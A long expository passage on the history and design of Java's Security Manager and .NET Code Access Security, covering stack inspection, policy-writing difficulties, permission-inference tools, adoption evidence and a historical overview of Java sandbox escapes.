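Pistoia and colleagues objected that the history-based rule can block a program because it ran harmless code earlier. In their example, a program calls a component with no permissions, which prints "The program has started". The program then tries to open a file for writing, and the check blocks it, even though the component has no influence over the file. If the developer swaps the two steps, the program works. Such an error could remain hidden until someone ran the components in the wrong order.

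Abadi and Fournet expected this to be rare in existing software, because few trusted libraries relied on partially trusted code. That was a reasonable guess about .NET in 2003, but it applies less well to the programs that most needed a permission system, which mixed trusted and untrusted components by design. Abadi and Fournet had written parts of the mechanism but had not fully built it into .NET, so they had not measured its speed or how many programs it would break.

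### Combining permissions with information flow

Pistoia and colleagues wanted to check all the code that had influenced an operation and no other code. Their model, information-based access control, keeps ordinary stack inspection and adds a label to every value. The label is a set of permissions, and it shrinks as less trusted code influences the value. When a program stores the result of a calculation in a variable, the new label is

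label = P ∩ S ∩ R

where R is the label of the result, S contains the permissions of the code doing the storing, and P reflects the values that decided whether the program would reach this point. A permission check must pass on the stack and also on the label of every value that the protected operation reads.

If a component with no permissions returns a file name, the name has an empty label, so the program cannot use it to open a file that requires a permission. In the example of the harmless message, the program supplies the file name itself. The name carries the program's own permissions, and the check passes. The three approaches give different results on Pistoia and colleagues' examples:

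| What the untrusted code does | Stack inspection | History-based | Information-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the name of the file to open | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| Changes the name of a log file that a library opens with a privilege assertion | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| Prints a message before the program opens its own file | Allows | Refuses | Allows |

The model needs the set P because untrusted code can influence a value without supplying it. Suppose a program changes a file name only if a plug-in returns "yes". If the plug-in returns "no", the name stays the same, but the plug-in has still determined which file the program will open. The runtime must therefore reduce the label of any variable that the program would have changed on the path it did not take. Monitoring the program as it runs does not reveal those variables, so the model also requires an analysis of the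 program's code.

Pistoia and colleagues proved, for a small programming language, that if a value passes the check, then untrusted inputs have not influenced it. Their method requires a label on every value and many additional checks. They also proposed doing all the work before the program runs, which would find every violation but might report false alarms. They had implemented only the part that looked for untrusted values inside privilege assertions.

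Their model would still block some legitimate programs. A trusted program might check that a file name supplied by a plug-in refers to a temporary folder, but the check does not restore the permissions missing from the name's label. The developers would have to redesign the program or give the plug-in the missing permissions, even though the plug-in never opens a file itself.

### Object capabilities

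In an object-capability system, a reference to an object is also the right to use it, and the system makes no further check. At Tymshare, a user would have given the compiler a reference to an output file instead of a name, and a user with no reference to the billing file could not have passed one. Java already worked partly in this way. Oracle's *Secure Coding Guidelines for Java SE* (2025) calls it "primarily an object-capability language" and advises developers to check permission once and then return an object that needs no more checks. For example, a Java program needs permission to open a file for writing, but any code that later obtains the open file object can write to it, so leaked references are dangerous. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy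 attack. Trusted code may hold its own reference to a protected file, and an attacker who cannot supply one may still influence which reference the code uses. Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities could prevent all such attacks only under restrictions that made their model language useless for almost any practical purpose. With fewer restrictions, the system had to track where values came from, much as Pistoia and colleagues had proposed.

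## Why was it so hard to write a correct policy?

A correct policy gave each piece of code every permission it needed and no others. If the policy left out a needed permission, the program failed when it tried the operation that required it. An attacker who took control of the code could use any unnecessary permissions it had. Few developers knew exactly what their programs needed, because most protected operations took place inside libraries that other people had written.

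### A program that reads one directory

Suppose a Java program called Summary counts the lines in each file in the directory `/srv/reports`, and uses a logging library to record its progress. Its main part might look like this:

```
Log.info("Starting");
for (File f : new File("/srv/reports").listFiles()) {
    Log.info(f.getName() + ": " + countLines(f));
}
```

The developer wants Summary to read that directory and nothing else, so a first policy might be:

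```
grant codeBase "file:/opt/summary/summary.jar" {
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/srv/reports/*", "read";
};
```

The `codeBase` part identifies the code, here a JAR file (a package of compiled Java code). The next line gives the kind of permission, its target and the permitted action. The asterisk stands for every file in the directory.

This policy is too strict even without the logger. Listing a directory requires permission to read the directory itself, and the asterisk covers only its contents, so the developer has to add a second line for `/srv/reports`. Oracle's *Permissions in the JDK* has a long table of such requirements. For example, deleting a file requires a different permission from writing to it, and reading a Java system property (a named setting) requires permission for that property. Oracle warned that the table was incomplete.

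The logger needs its own entry. This one is a shortened version of the permissions that developers at the Apache Software Foundation gave to the logger in Tomcat, their web server:

```
grant codeBase "file:/opt/summary/logger.jar" {
    permission java.util.PropertyPermission "summary.home", "read";
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/opt/summary/conf/logging.properties", "read";
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/opt/summary/logs", "read,write";
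    permission java.io.FilePermission "/opt/summary/logs/*", "read,write";
    permission java.lang.RuntimePermission "shutdownHooks";
};
```

These permissions let the logger find the program's home directory, read its own settings, create the log directory if it is missing and write log files. The last line lets it register a function that Java runs when the program ends, to save any remaining messages.

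Summary still doesn't work. When the logger opens a log file, the call stack contains frames from both JAR files, and stack inspection requires both to have permission to write there. The same is true of the logger's other permissions, so the developer has to copy all five lines into the entry for `summary.jar`, which then has seven permissions instead of two. Summary can now write to the log files directly, so an attacker who took control of it through a malformed report could erase the record of the attack.

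If Summary used a spreadsheet library that wrote log messages, that library would need the five permissions too. OpenJDK called this the "viral growth of permissions" and pointed out that it violates least privilege, since the callers don't need these permissions for their own work.

The logger's developers could prevent it by putting each protected operation inside a `doPrivileged` call. The check would then stop at the logger, and Summary would go back to two permissions. *SWORD4J* (Habeck, Koved and Pistoia, 2008) used a logger as its example of code that should do this, because a program should be able to write a log message without having access to the log file. But it also described the work as tedious, because developers had to wrap each operation in a new object, pass values in and out of it, and trace whether a less trusted caller could influence those values. The logger's developers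 had to do all this, while most of the benefit went to the few people who used their library with the Security Manager turned on.

### Finding the missing permissions

Developers usually worked out a policy by trial and error. *Access Rights Analysis for Java* (Koved, Pistoia and Kershenbaum, 2002) reported that documentation of the permissions a library needed was often missing, misleading or out of date. Developers therefore ran the program, waited for it to fail, added the permission named in the error and ran it again. At each failure they also had to work out which code on the stack lacked the permission, and whether to grant it or add a privilege assertion.

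The process could find only the permissions that the tests used. Suppose the logger deletes its oldest log file once the directory holds 100. The policy above lets it read and write log files but not delete them. Summary could pass all its tests and then fail months later, when the logger first tried to delete a file.

The format of the policy file also caused trouble. In *Modeling and Analyzing Security Requirements for Java* (2008), a student project that Sun sponsored, Cialdea and Politz complained of long names and repeated typing. A single string often combined several pieces of information, such as a computer's address and a port number. Developers had to enter each permission separately, even for tasks that always needed the same group of permissions. A syntax error could also make a permission check fail, and Habeck and colleagues found that Java gave few clues to the reason.

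A finished policy could also become outdated. Firmstone defended the Security Manager in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, but advised developers to keep a separate policy for each version of Java because the same task could require different permissions in each. Updating a library could also change which permissions were needed.

Habeck found that writing the policy for one plug-in for the Eclipse development tool and adding its privilege assertions took six weeks of full-time work, even with IBM's early analysis tools. That was as long as the Eclipse project allowed between milestones, and Eclipse had many plug-ins.

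### AllPermission

Java offered a quick way out, a permission that includes all the others:

```
permission java.security.AllPermission;
```

With this line in the entries for both JAR files, Summary works immediately and keeps working when the logger deletes old files. But Summary can also read, change or delete any file that the user running it can. According to Apache's Tomcat manual, granting AllPermission was just like running the server without a Security Manager.

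Sun's engineers expected that developers would be tempted to grant their code every permission. *Permissions in JDK1.2*, the documentation for the first version of Java with detailed policies, told developers to use AllPermission only for testing, or in extremely rare cases where they completely trusted a program and listing its permissions would be "prohibitively cumbersome". But such cases were not rare for ordinary developers. In 2024, Mullan and Buckley wrote that, in their experience, most of the few applications that turned on the Security Manager gave all permissions to their code.

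Tomcat's developers, for example, had given the server's own logger AllPermission in the default policy. Thomas (2007), in *Apache Tomcat's default security policy is too open*, reported that an untrusted web application could supply its own logging settings, including the directory and the beginning of the file name. The application could then use the logger as a confused deputy to create or overwrite any file that the server process was allowed to change. The developers replaced AllPermission with a list of nine permissions, such as reading one settings file and writing to one log directory.

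The shorter list of permissions broke programs that had worked before. In a troubleshooting note titled *Tomcat*, a developer reported many errors after an upgrade because the policy no longer let the server read the logging settings of one of its example applications. The developer fixed this by editing the policy again.

Even careful policy writers sometimes gave code full permissions. In a 2021 change to Tomcat's policy, Fedora's packagers declined to trust a whole directory of Java libraries because that would permit "too many unknowns". Instead, they named the one library they needed, a compiler, and gave it AllPermission, which includes every other permission.

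### All or nothing

Some developers wanted much less than a complete policy. The developer of Summary might want only to stop it from reading files outside `/srv/reports` and allow everything else. A policy file could not express this. Turning on the Security Manager turned on every check in the class library, so the developer had to grant permissions for writing files, reading system properties and everything else the program did, just to restrict which files it read.

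Java also had no negative permissions, so a policy could not, for example, allow everything except reading files. OpenJDK cited both gaps as reasons why few developers used the system. Developers could get around them by writing their own Security Manager, and some did so to block a single operation, but they then had to program the rules in Java instead of writing them in a policy file.

Negative permissions would have been easier to use but also easier to evade. If a policy allowed everything except reading files, Summary could start another program to read them. To prevent this, the developer would have to forbid every indirect way of reading files, which again requires detailed knowledge of the class library.

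.NET did let developers refuse permissions, but this worked poorly. With the RequestRefuse command, an assembly gave up the permissions its developer listed and kept the rest. Microsoft's *Security Changes in the .NET Framework 4* explained that developers could easily overlook a harmful permission, and that a list written for one version would not include permissions introduced in the next. Another command, RequestOptional, refused every permission except those the developer listed as usable, which surprised developers who had left something off the list. Microsoft stopped enforcing both commands in .NET Framework 4.

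### Tools that infer permissions

If a program's code determines which permissions it needs, a tool should be able to work out much of the policy. Koved and colleagues at IBM built one that used static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Their tool first draws a graph of the calls that each function could make. It then finds the permission checks and works backward to the functions that could lead to them. For each function n, the required permissions are

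RP(n) = CP(n) ∪ RP(s₁) ∪ RP(s₂) ∪ …

where CP(n) is the permission that n itself checks, if any, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the functions that n can call. Functions may call each other in a loop, so the tool repeats the calculation until the sets stop growing. At a privilege assertion, it passes the permissions back to the function that made the assertion but no further. For a new thread, it passes them back to the code that created the thread, whose restrictions the thread inherits.

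In one test, the tool analyzed a two-line program that turned on the Security Manager and printed the location of the user's home directory. It correctly found that the program needed three permissions: one to create a Security Manager, one to install it and one to read the system property containing that location. The analysis had to cover more than 5,000 classes from Java's library and took 38 seconds. A much larger test, on part of a benchmark for business software, covered more than 21,000 classes and took 101 seconds on a 933 MHz computer. The tool could also write the policy file, leaving out any permission that another one already included.

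The method had two main limits. First, it considered every path through the code, including paths the program would never take, so it could recommend unnecessary permissions. Second, it often could not determine values that were set only at run time. Summary gets the names of its reports by listing a directory, so the tool could detect that it reads files but not which ones, and the developer would have to fill in the target. Cialdea and Politz noted that no tool can solve this completely, because predicting every value a program will use is undecidable, meaning that no method works for all programs.

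IBM's later tool, SWORD4J, ran the analysis inside Eclipse. A full analysis of a small or medium-sized project took 2 to 15 minutes, which developers found too slow, so Habeck and colleagues computed the requirements of libraries in advance, and the tool looked them up as the developer typed. It could add a missing permission to the policy or insert a `doPrivileged` call in a few clicks. The researchers aimed to cut the work at least tenfold, but developers still had to run some tests, partly because the analysis did not cover all the code that Java calls outside the runtime.

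Firmstone recommended a tool that writes a policy by recording every permission a program uses while the developer performs its usual tasks. The tool captures actual file names, which static analysis may miss, but it would not record that the logger sometimes deletes files unless the logger deleted one during the run.

Both kinds of tool infer what code does, which may differ from what it should be allowed to do. If the logger secretly sent usage data to its manufacturer, either tool would add permission for that connection to the policy. Firmstone therefore told developers to read the generated file and remove any permissions that a library should not have. Reviewing the file is much easier than writing a policy from scratch, but the reviewer still has to be able to recognize an inappropriate permission.

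OpenJDK nevertheless listed the lack of inference tools among the obstacles in 2021, nearly two decades after IBM's first results. Sun's graphical editor, Policy Tool, helped with the syntax, but developers still had to work out which permissions to enter. OpenJDK removed it in version 10.

### Policy levels in .NET

In .NET, administrators wrote much of the policy, and an assembly normally kept only the permissions that every policy level granted. Leaving aside the optional application level, the result was

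G = E ∩ M ∩ U

where E, M and U are the permissions from the enterprise, machine and user levels. Suppose a company has a .NET version of Summary that needs to read files and use the screen:

| Level | Permissions for Summary |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | files, network, screen |
| Machine | network, screen |
| User | files, screen |
| Result | screen |

Summary cannot read files because the machine level does not grant that permission, although the other two levels do. Granting it again at the user level would change nothing. Whoever fixes this has to find the level responsible and have the right to change it.

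Developers could not tell from their own code and settings which permissions an assembly would receive. Dai, who worked on the security of the .NET runtime, wrote that an assembly could receive fewer permissions than intended, and that the result could vary between computers, users and versions of the runtime. Even programs that loaded other people's assemblies, such as web servers and databases, had this problem. They might choose suitable evidence for an assembly, but an administrator's rules could then give it different permissions from the ones they intended.

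Each version of the runtime also had its own policy settings, and installing a new version did not copy the old ones. An administrator who had built an elaborate policy for .NET Framework 1.1 had to redo it by hand for version 2.0. Microsoft said that companies had no good way to distribute policy changes to all their computers, and admitted that caspol, the command-line program for editing policy, was "nobody's favorite tool".

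### The network share

One of the most common problems arose when a developer shared a program with colleagues. On the developer's computer, the program's evidence put it in the "My Computer" zone, and it ran with full trust. When colleagues ran the same program from a shared network folder, its evidence put it in the "Local Intranet" zone, which had fewer permissions. The program tried to do something those permissions did not cover and stopped with a security error that the developer had never seen.

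Microsoft's *Security Policy in the v4 CLR* listed three ways around this. A company could change the policy on every computer that would run the program. It could distribute the program another way, such as through ClickOnce, Microsoft's system for installing programs over a network. Or it could rewrite the program in native code, which runs without the .NET runtime.

The last option made the restriction useless against an attacker, though honest developers still had to deal with it. Code Access Security applied only to .NET programs, so someone who wanted to attack a colleague's computer could put a native program in the same folder, and it would run with all the user's rights.

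The restriction could in theory still limit accidents, such as a non-malicious program deleting the wrong files. But the policy gave the same program fewer rights because of the folder it started from, regardless of what the program needed.

Microsoft concluded that running a program amounts to deciding to trust it, and that Windows should enforce any limits because it could apply them to both native and .NET programs. An update to .NET Framework 3.5 treated programs that users started from a network share as if they were on the local disk. By default, version 4 gave full trust to every program that a user started directly, though web servers and other hosts could still restrict the code they loaded.

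### Permissions that amount to full trust

A policy could look strict and still give code complete control. Microsoft's *Dangerous Permissions and Policy Administration* warned that there was usually no defense against malicious code that held certain permissions. UnmanagedCode let an assembly call native code, which the runtime could not restrict. SkipVerification exempted it from the checks that guaranteed memory safety. ControlPolicy let it change the policy, and ControlEvidence let it supply false evidence about where code came from.

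Java also had permissions that gave a program the means to remove all its restrictions. Code with `setSecurityManager` could replace the Security Manager, and code that could write to every file could overwrite the Java runtime. The policy file did not distinguish these permissions from less powerful ones. `setSecurityManager` and the logger's `shutdownHooks`, for example, were both written as a `RuntimePermission`.

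Permissions that were harmless on their own could also be dangerous in combination. Suppose Summary may write files in `/opt/tools` and may run one particular program there, which converts reports to another format. Neither permission alone lets it run a program of its choice, but with both it can overwrite the converter with a different program and then run that. The new program runs as a separate process, so the Security Manager does not restrict it.

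OpenJDK acknowledged that a series of safe operations could have an effect that would normally require a more powerful permission. A reviewer therefore had to consider each new permission along with all the others, including those of other code that the program could call.

### Two levels of trust in .NET 4

The review problem was worse when assemblies with different permissions shared an application domain. Suppose one partially trusted assembly has permission to read customer records and caches some in memory, while another has almost no permissions. If the second assembly requests a cached record, the first can return it without opening a file, and so without triggering a permission check. The first assembly's own code has to check whether the caller should receive the record.

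Microsoft's engineers reviewed their fully trusted libraries for such mistakes, but according to Dai, developers did not usually do the same for partially trusted assemblies. The number of cases to check also grew quickly with the number of assemblies. Ten assemblies, each with a different permission set, form 90 pairs of caller and callee, not counting longer chains of calls. Dai doubted that anyone could be certain every combination was secure.

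.NET Framework 4 limited each domain to two permission sets, full trust and a single set that the host supplies for all partially trusted assemblies. The host also lists the assemblies that receive full trust, and those in the computer's shared library store receive it too. The runtime no longer works out permissions from evidence or policy levels, so the host determines exactly what each assembly gets. Microsoft had offered this way of creating a domain since version 2.0, but now it was the only one the company fully supported.

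Microsoft combined this with a rule called security transparency, which divides code into three categories. Transparent code, which includes everything in partial trust, cannot assert permissions or call native code. Critical code can do both, but transparent code cannot call it directly. Transparent code can call a small amount of "safe critical" code, which must check each request before passing it on to critical code. Reviewers could concentrate on the safe critical code instead of checking every possible pair of assemblies.

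The drawback was a coarser form of least privilege. A host that ran Summary under these rules could put the logger in partial trust, and then Summary and the logger would both hold every permission that either needed. Or it could give the logger full trust and rely on the logger's developers to check every request, although the logger needed only to read its settings and write to one directory.

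## Who used these systems, and for what?

Few Java developers turned on the Security Manager, and many of those who did wanted only to catch particular calls, such as one that would shut down the whole program. Others used it for security. The makers of Elasticsearch, a search server, turned it on for all their users, and some organizations ran the Security Manager on private servers. In .NET, a host such as a web server usually chose the permissions, so application developers rarely wrote a policy. Nobody had good usage figures for either system.

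### The evidence that use was rare

OpenJDK wrote in 2021 that adoption of the Security Manager had been low for a quarter of a century and that only a handful of applications came with policy files, but it gave no numbers. That September, James Doyle, whose organization used the Security Manager on its servers, asked on OpenJDK's mailing list whether anyone had measured its use. Sean Mullan of Oracle answered that the judgment was based on data gathered over the years, including bug reports, surveys, outside studies and source code searches, but he gave no figures either.

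The one figure that circulated came from Ron Pressler of Oracle, who put use at under 0.1% of codebases. Tribble (2021) replied in *JEP411*, a long mailing-list thread about the proposal, "It appears that my employer's codebase is in that 0.1%." Geertjan Wielenga (2021), who spoke up for users of the NetBeans development tool, asked where the figure came from. He also doubted that codebases were the right thing to count, since removal would affect everyone who used the resulting programs. Elasticsearch, for example, counts as one codebase however many companies run it.

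Pressler (2021) later conceded that there was "no conclusive proof" of low use, but said anyone could search the public code on GitHub and Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, and see how few libraries had the privilege assertions they needed to work well under a Security Manager. This is decent evidence about published code but much weaker evidence about a company's own servers. An administrator there can turn on the Security Manager with a command-line option and a local policy file, and has no reason to publish either.

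Oracle's engineers also relied on experience. Bateman (2021) had rarely come across servers that used the Security Manager to enforce security, and had been at Java conferences where sessions on the subject drew fewer than ten people. This experience is biased, because an administrator whose policy works has little reason to contact Oracle. But Brian Stansberry of Red Hat, who led the development of the WildFly application server, had a similar impression. Stansberry was urging colleagues not to break WildFly's support for the Security Manager, but he wrote that for decades the vast majority of calls to the Security Manager's interface had enforced nothing, because users had not turned it on.

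Given all this evidence, it would be very surprising if the Security Manager had been in common use. But OpenJDK could not determine from it whether one server in a hundred used the Security Manager or one in ten thousand.

### How well developers used it

Mullan and Buckley also relied on experience for their claim that most of the few users granted their code every permission. The best independent evidence comes from *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (2015), which compared how benign open-source applications interacted with the Security Manager with the behavior of exploits, programs written to escape it. Coker, Maass and colleagues suspected that Java gave developers more flexibility than they needed, and that the extra complexity mainly helped attackers.

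Coker and colleagues found that developers regularly misunderstood or misused the security mechanisms, and that benign programs left much of the mechanisms' flexibility unused. Exploits interacted with the Security Manager in clearly different ways, which suggested that Java could forbid what only the exploits did. From this comparison, the researchers derived one rule restricting changes to the Security Manager and another restricting privilege escalation, in which code obtains rights beyond those it started with. When they enforced the rules on running programs, the rules stopped what they called a representative proportion of modern Java 7 exploits and did not break the benign applications.

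The study examined how developers used the Security Manager, so we can't tell from it how many did. It independently supports OpenJDK's complaint that the system was too complicated for ordinary developers. Unlike OpenJDK, however, Coker and colleagues wanted to keep the sandbox and build the two rules into Java. At the time, the sandbox still protected people who ran applets. Six years later applets were gone, and most of the people the rules would have protected had been applet users.

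### Elasticsearch and Tomcat

Elasticsearch was probably the most thorough user of the Security Manager. Its developer, Elastic, turned it on by default and limited each class to the permissions it needed. Elastic's *Scripting and the Java Security Manager* explained that this mattered particularly for scripts. Elasticsearch could run scripts in languages such as Groovy and JavaScript, which could do anything Java could, including writing files and connecting to other machines. Without a sandbox, someone who could submit a script might take over the server.

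Elasticsearch installed the Security Manager before it loaded any plug-ins and opened its network connections only after a final round of checks, according to *Elasticsearch Securing a search engine while maintaining usability*, slides by the Elastic engineer Reelsen. Each plug-in could have its own permissions. Users had been unable to disable the Security Manager since version 5.0.0, according to a reply in the forum thread *How should I disable the security manager?* They could still get around it with a custom policy that included AllPermission, so Elastic forbade that in production too, as it announced in *Breaking changes in 6.2*.

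Elastic's developers had to do a lot of work on other people's code to achieve this. In another talk, *Security … more than an operations topic*, the engineer warned that many libraries had never been tested with a Security Manager and could behave in unknown ways under one. Even with a correct policy, the Security Manager could not stop a program from using up all the server's memory.

Tomcat's developers also supplied a policy file, but administrators had to turn the Security Manager on with a startup option and then work out the permissions for their own web applications, which OpenJDK called a "practically insurmountable challenge". The two projects differed partly because Elastic's developers chose nearly all the code in their server, so they could write one policy and test it once for everybody, while Tomcat's developers didn't know which applications people would load into theirs.

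### Watching and blocking calls

Bateman thought that most actual uses had little to do with Java's security model. The library's permission checks simply gave developers a convenient place to intercept sensitive operations. A developer could write a custom Security Manager that allowed everything except the one call they cared about:

```
class NoExit extends SecurityManager {
    public void checkExit(int status) {
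        throw new SecurityException("exit blocked");
    }
    public void checkPermission(Permission p) { }
}
```

`System.exit` ends the whole Java process. If a plug-in calls it inside a development tool, the tool closes too, perhaps with unsaved work. With `NoExit` installed, the library first calls `checkExit`, which throws an exception that stops the shutdown. The empty `checkPermission` function allows nearly everything else. `NoExit` needs no policy file or protection domains, and it never walks the stack.

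In April 2021, the NetBeans developers described several ways they used the Java Security Manager. It let NetBeans block accidental exits. When a user's own program tried to exit inside NetBeans, NetBeans closed that program's windows instead. It identified those windows by tracking a permission check that Java made whenever a program opened a window. In tests, the developers monitored file access to catch unnecessary disk use that could slow NetBeans down. They also used the checks to warn about obsolete settings and unsupported parts of Java. The developers wrote that NetBeans did not use the Security Manager "to guarantee security".

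In Inside Java's *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (2021), Pressler described a similar use in unit tests, which check small pieces of a program automatically. A test could use the Security Manager to confirm that a function did or did not read a file.

Interception makes the adoption figures harder to interpret. A search for programs that install a Security Manager will find NetBeans, which used one for interception, so it overstates how many developers wanted a sandbox. But removing the Security Manager would also break programs that use it for interception. Mullan and Buckley added that interception did not protect against malicious code, which had countless ways around it.

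Some custom managers were still meant for security. In *New candidate JEP*, the thread that announced the proposal, a developer wrote that the business software company Atlassian used one to help prevent server-side request forgery. In this attack, an outsider tricks a server into sending requests, often to internal machines that the outsider cannot reach directly.

### Private servers and security checklists

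Posts to the mailing lists also described a few organizations that used the Security Manager much as its designers had intended. Doyle's organization ran its own server applications as well as vendors'. For each one, it listed the files, hosts, ports and web addresses the application needed and denied everything else. This was meant to stop an attacker who exploited a bug from reaching the rest of the machine. The organization was subject to compliance oversight and relied on these policies among other controls.

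Tribble's employer ran a server that used a commercial library nobody there could modify. Its developers installed a Security Manager just before calling the library and removed it afterward. They already ran the whole process in a sandbox, but it could not distinguish the library's file and network access from that of their own code. Tribble was not attached to Java's existing interface and only wanted some way to give different parts of a program different permissions.

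Both cases came to light because someone happened to read about the proposal and wrote in. Official security checklists suggest there may have been others. The US Defense Department's guide for Tomcat 9, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The Java Security Manager must be enabled* (2023), told administrators to run the server with the Security Manager and rated failure to do so as a medium-severity finding. The equivalent rule for an older server, JBoss 6.3, was rated high, and STIG Viewer (2025) still listed it in February 2025. The Center for Internet Security publishes similar benchmarks, which the security company Tenable turns into automated checks. Tenable's *9.1 Starting Tomcat with Security Manager* gave the same instruction. Tenable's *3.2 Ensure JDK Security Manager is Enabled*, a check for an IBM server, did too, but noted that the feature was due to be removed.

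A rule requiring the Security Manager does not prove that administrators used it. The Tomcat guide noted that administrators often would not know what permissions a commercial application needed. If trial and error on a test machine did not produce a working policy, a security officer could formally accept the risk of running without the Security Manager. Many administrators may well have used this exception, but there are no published counts.

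### Hosts in .NET

Many people encountered .NET Code Access Security through hosts, which are programs that run other code. In 2010, Shawn Farkas of Microsoft explained how two of them worked. One was ASP.NET, Microsoft's framework for websites, which created an application domain for each site and gave the site's own code a fixed set of permissions. One common choice, Medium Trust, suited companies that kept many customers' websites on one server.

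ClickOnce took the permission set from a manifest, a file that describes the application. Microsoft designed ClickOnce to give all of a program's code the same permissions, so it never depended on the policy levels and code groups that caused administrators so much trouble.

SQL Server, Microsoft's database, could run .NET code inside the database and offered three permission levels. SAFE code could do calculations and use the local data, EXTERNAL_ACCESS code could also use files and the network, and UNSAFE code was unrestricted. Silverlight, a browser plug-in, offered even less choice. It ran applications on web pages as transparent code, and only Microsoft's own libraries could contain the critical code that performed dangerous operations.

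These hosts avoided much of the difficulty of writing policies because someone who understood the host chose a few permission sets for thousands of applications. The sets were coarse, so a site that needed one extra permission might have to move to a higher level of trust. Still, the approach was closer to Elastic's than to Tomcat's, because most of the people it protected never had to write a policy.

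Figures for .NET are no better than those for Java. An online catalog of .NET's interfaces records the share of programs that refer to *CodeAccessPermission*, the class that provides Demand and Assert. It is 45.5% in a collection labeled as a compatibility lab for the .NET Framework, 2.0% on NuGet, the public store of .NET packages, and 1.2% in data from an upgrade-planning tool. The highest figure is almost forty times the lowest, so an estimate of adoption depends heavily on which programs one counts. None of the three shows how often code ran in partial trust. A library might issue Demands for years without refusing any of them if all its callers had full trust.

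### What silence can show

Java 17, released in September 2021, printed a warning whenever someone turned on the Security Manager. Three years later, Mullan and Buckley reported that Java 17 and later versions had been widely adopted and that they had seen hardly any discussion of the warnings. They concluded that the Security Manager was "almost completely irrelevant to current Java developers". In December 2024, Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* repeated the point, citing a "near absence of community feedback". Pressler had made an early form of this argument in May 2021, when the proposal was a few weeks old, saying that very few of Java's millions of users had objected.

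The argument has some force, because the warnings could not be turned off, and people would surely have asked about them in public if even a few percent of Java servers had been printing them. But most production programs were not running a version that could print the warnings, which weakens the argument. New Relic's *2024 State of the Java Ecosystem* (2024) reported that 9% of the applications the company monitored ran on Java 17 in 2023, and 35% in 2024. Organizations with strict security controls may well have been slower than most to upgrade.

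Some of the reaction also came before the warnings. According to Apache NetBeans' *NetBeans does not start on JDK build with JEP 411*, an early build of Java 17 with the proposed changes refused to let NetBeans install its custom manager, so the tool would not start. OpenJDK then softened the plan so that Java 17 would only print a warning and the refusal would become the default in Java 18, according to Apache NetBeans' *Better JEP 411 News* (2021). A failure is much harder to ignore than a warning, so a lack of complaints after Java 18 should be stronger evidence that few people used the Security Manager. But the first long-term support version with the change was Java 21, and only 1.4% of the applications in New Relic's data were using it six months after its release.

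The warnings also did not direct people to OpenJDK. When a program installed its own Security Manager, the message suggested contacting that program's maintainers. An administrator who did so would have complained to a vendor, perhaps in a private support request.

Wielenga (2022), in *deprecation of SecurityManager JEP 411*, argued that nobody could know how many people used the Security Manager unless it reported its use back to its makers, because people do not fill in surveys. Wielenga wanted OpenJDK to assume, without proof to the contrary, that it was very widely used and critical wherever it was used. This goes too far, because the same assumption would protect almost any old feature from removal, and public code does provide some evidence about usage. It is more reasonable to conclude that the lack of visible use ruled out widespread use but was only weak evidence against a few hundred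 or a few thousand private installations.

Even an exact count of users would not have measured how valuable the protection was. The Security Manager was off by default, and OpenJDK acknowledged that this made developers less interested in supporting it. Vendors sometimes discouraged its use too. When Red Hat introduced a tool that generated policies for its JBoss server, it wrote that writing them had been "pretty tedious" and that running with the Security Manager had not been recommended because it slowed programs down. Few people will use a feature under those conditions, even if they would like the protection. Elasticsearch's users got it without doing anything, and most apparently kept it until version 5 made it mandatory, since there is no sign of widespread objection.

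In February 2022, David Bowes of Lancaster University reported using the Security Manager "with great success" against Log4Shell. Researchers had disclosed this flaw in a very popular Java logging library two months earlier. It let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log a specially written message. Arjan Tijms, who worked on Java's server standards, did not dispute Bowes's success but questioned whether it justified the work of maintaining the Security Manager for everyone else. It had been available on all the other servers too, and Log4Shell had still been a serious problem because almost nobody had turned the Security Manager on. Tijms had long argued against depending on it in server code, and thought most people would do better to restrict outgoing connections from the virtual server.

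## Why did code keep escaping the sandboxes?

Code kept escaping because the sandboxes relied on a huge amount of trusted code, and an attacker often needed only one or two mistakes in it. Java, for example, stored its active Security Manager in a single private variable in the class library. Hostile code that cleared this variable turned off every permission check in the program, so an applet that started with almost no permissions could end up with all of them.

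### From the Princeton findings to the attacks of 2013

Researchers started finding flaws within months of Java's release. Wallach and Dean's *Security Flaws in the HotJava Web Browser* (1995) described several attacks on Sun's own browser. In February 1996, Dean, Felten and Wallach, all at Princeton, circulated descriptions of two flaws in software that Sun and Netscape had already released, as IEEE's *Java security not so hot?* (1996) reported. One let an applet connect to any machine the browser could reach, including those behind a company's firewall. Netscape fixed it in the next version. In March, David Hopwood at Oxford and the Princeton group each found ways for an applet to take complete control of the user's computer.

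"A Chronology of Problems," a section of McGraw and Felten's *Securing Java*, lists 16 serious problems from February 1996 to July 1998. For about six months in late 1996 nobody found a major hole, and some of Java's promoters began to claim that none were left. Then Sun released Java 1.1, and the Princeton group soon found a serious flaw in the release's new code-signing system. McGraw and Felten noticed that holes tended to turn up after major releases, which added many new features to an already complicated system.

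Java 7, which Oracle released in 2011 after taking over Sun, fits the same pattern. In *Java in(security)*, Gowdiak (2016) wrote that almost all the flaws that the research company Security Explorations reported in 2012 and 2013 were in code that Java 7 had added or changed. Many were of a type Sun had known about since 2005, when it received more than 20 reports of such flaws.

By then criminals and governments were using Java flaws too. According to Gowdiak, the attackers who broke into Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter in 2013 got in mainly through Java. Cisco, the network equipment company, attributed 91% of the signs of compromise it recorded that year to Java. This figure partly reflects how many computers had Java installed, so it doesn't show that Java had more flaws than other software. But the problem was serious enough that the US Department of Homeland Security advised people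 to disable Java.

Between December 2012 and January 2014, Oracle added a series of prompts that appeared before an applet could run. People had to decide whether they trusted an applet, a decision the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What 61 working exploits had in common

The best evidence about how the escapes worked is in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016). The researchers collected 87 exploits from public databases, attack toolkits and research companies. Most targeted Oracle's version of Java, 22 targeted IBM's and one targeted Apple's. The researchers ran each exploit with the default Security Manager turned on and, if the exploit was meant to disable it, checked whether it was still there afterward. They discarded the exploits that did not work, cut the others down to their essential code and merged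 those that did the same thing in the same way, which left 61.

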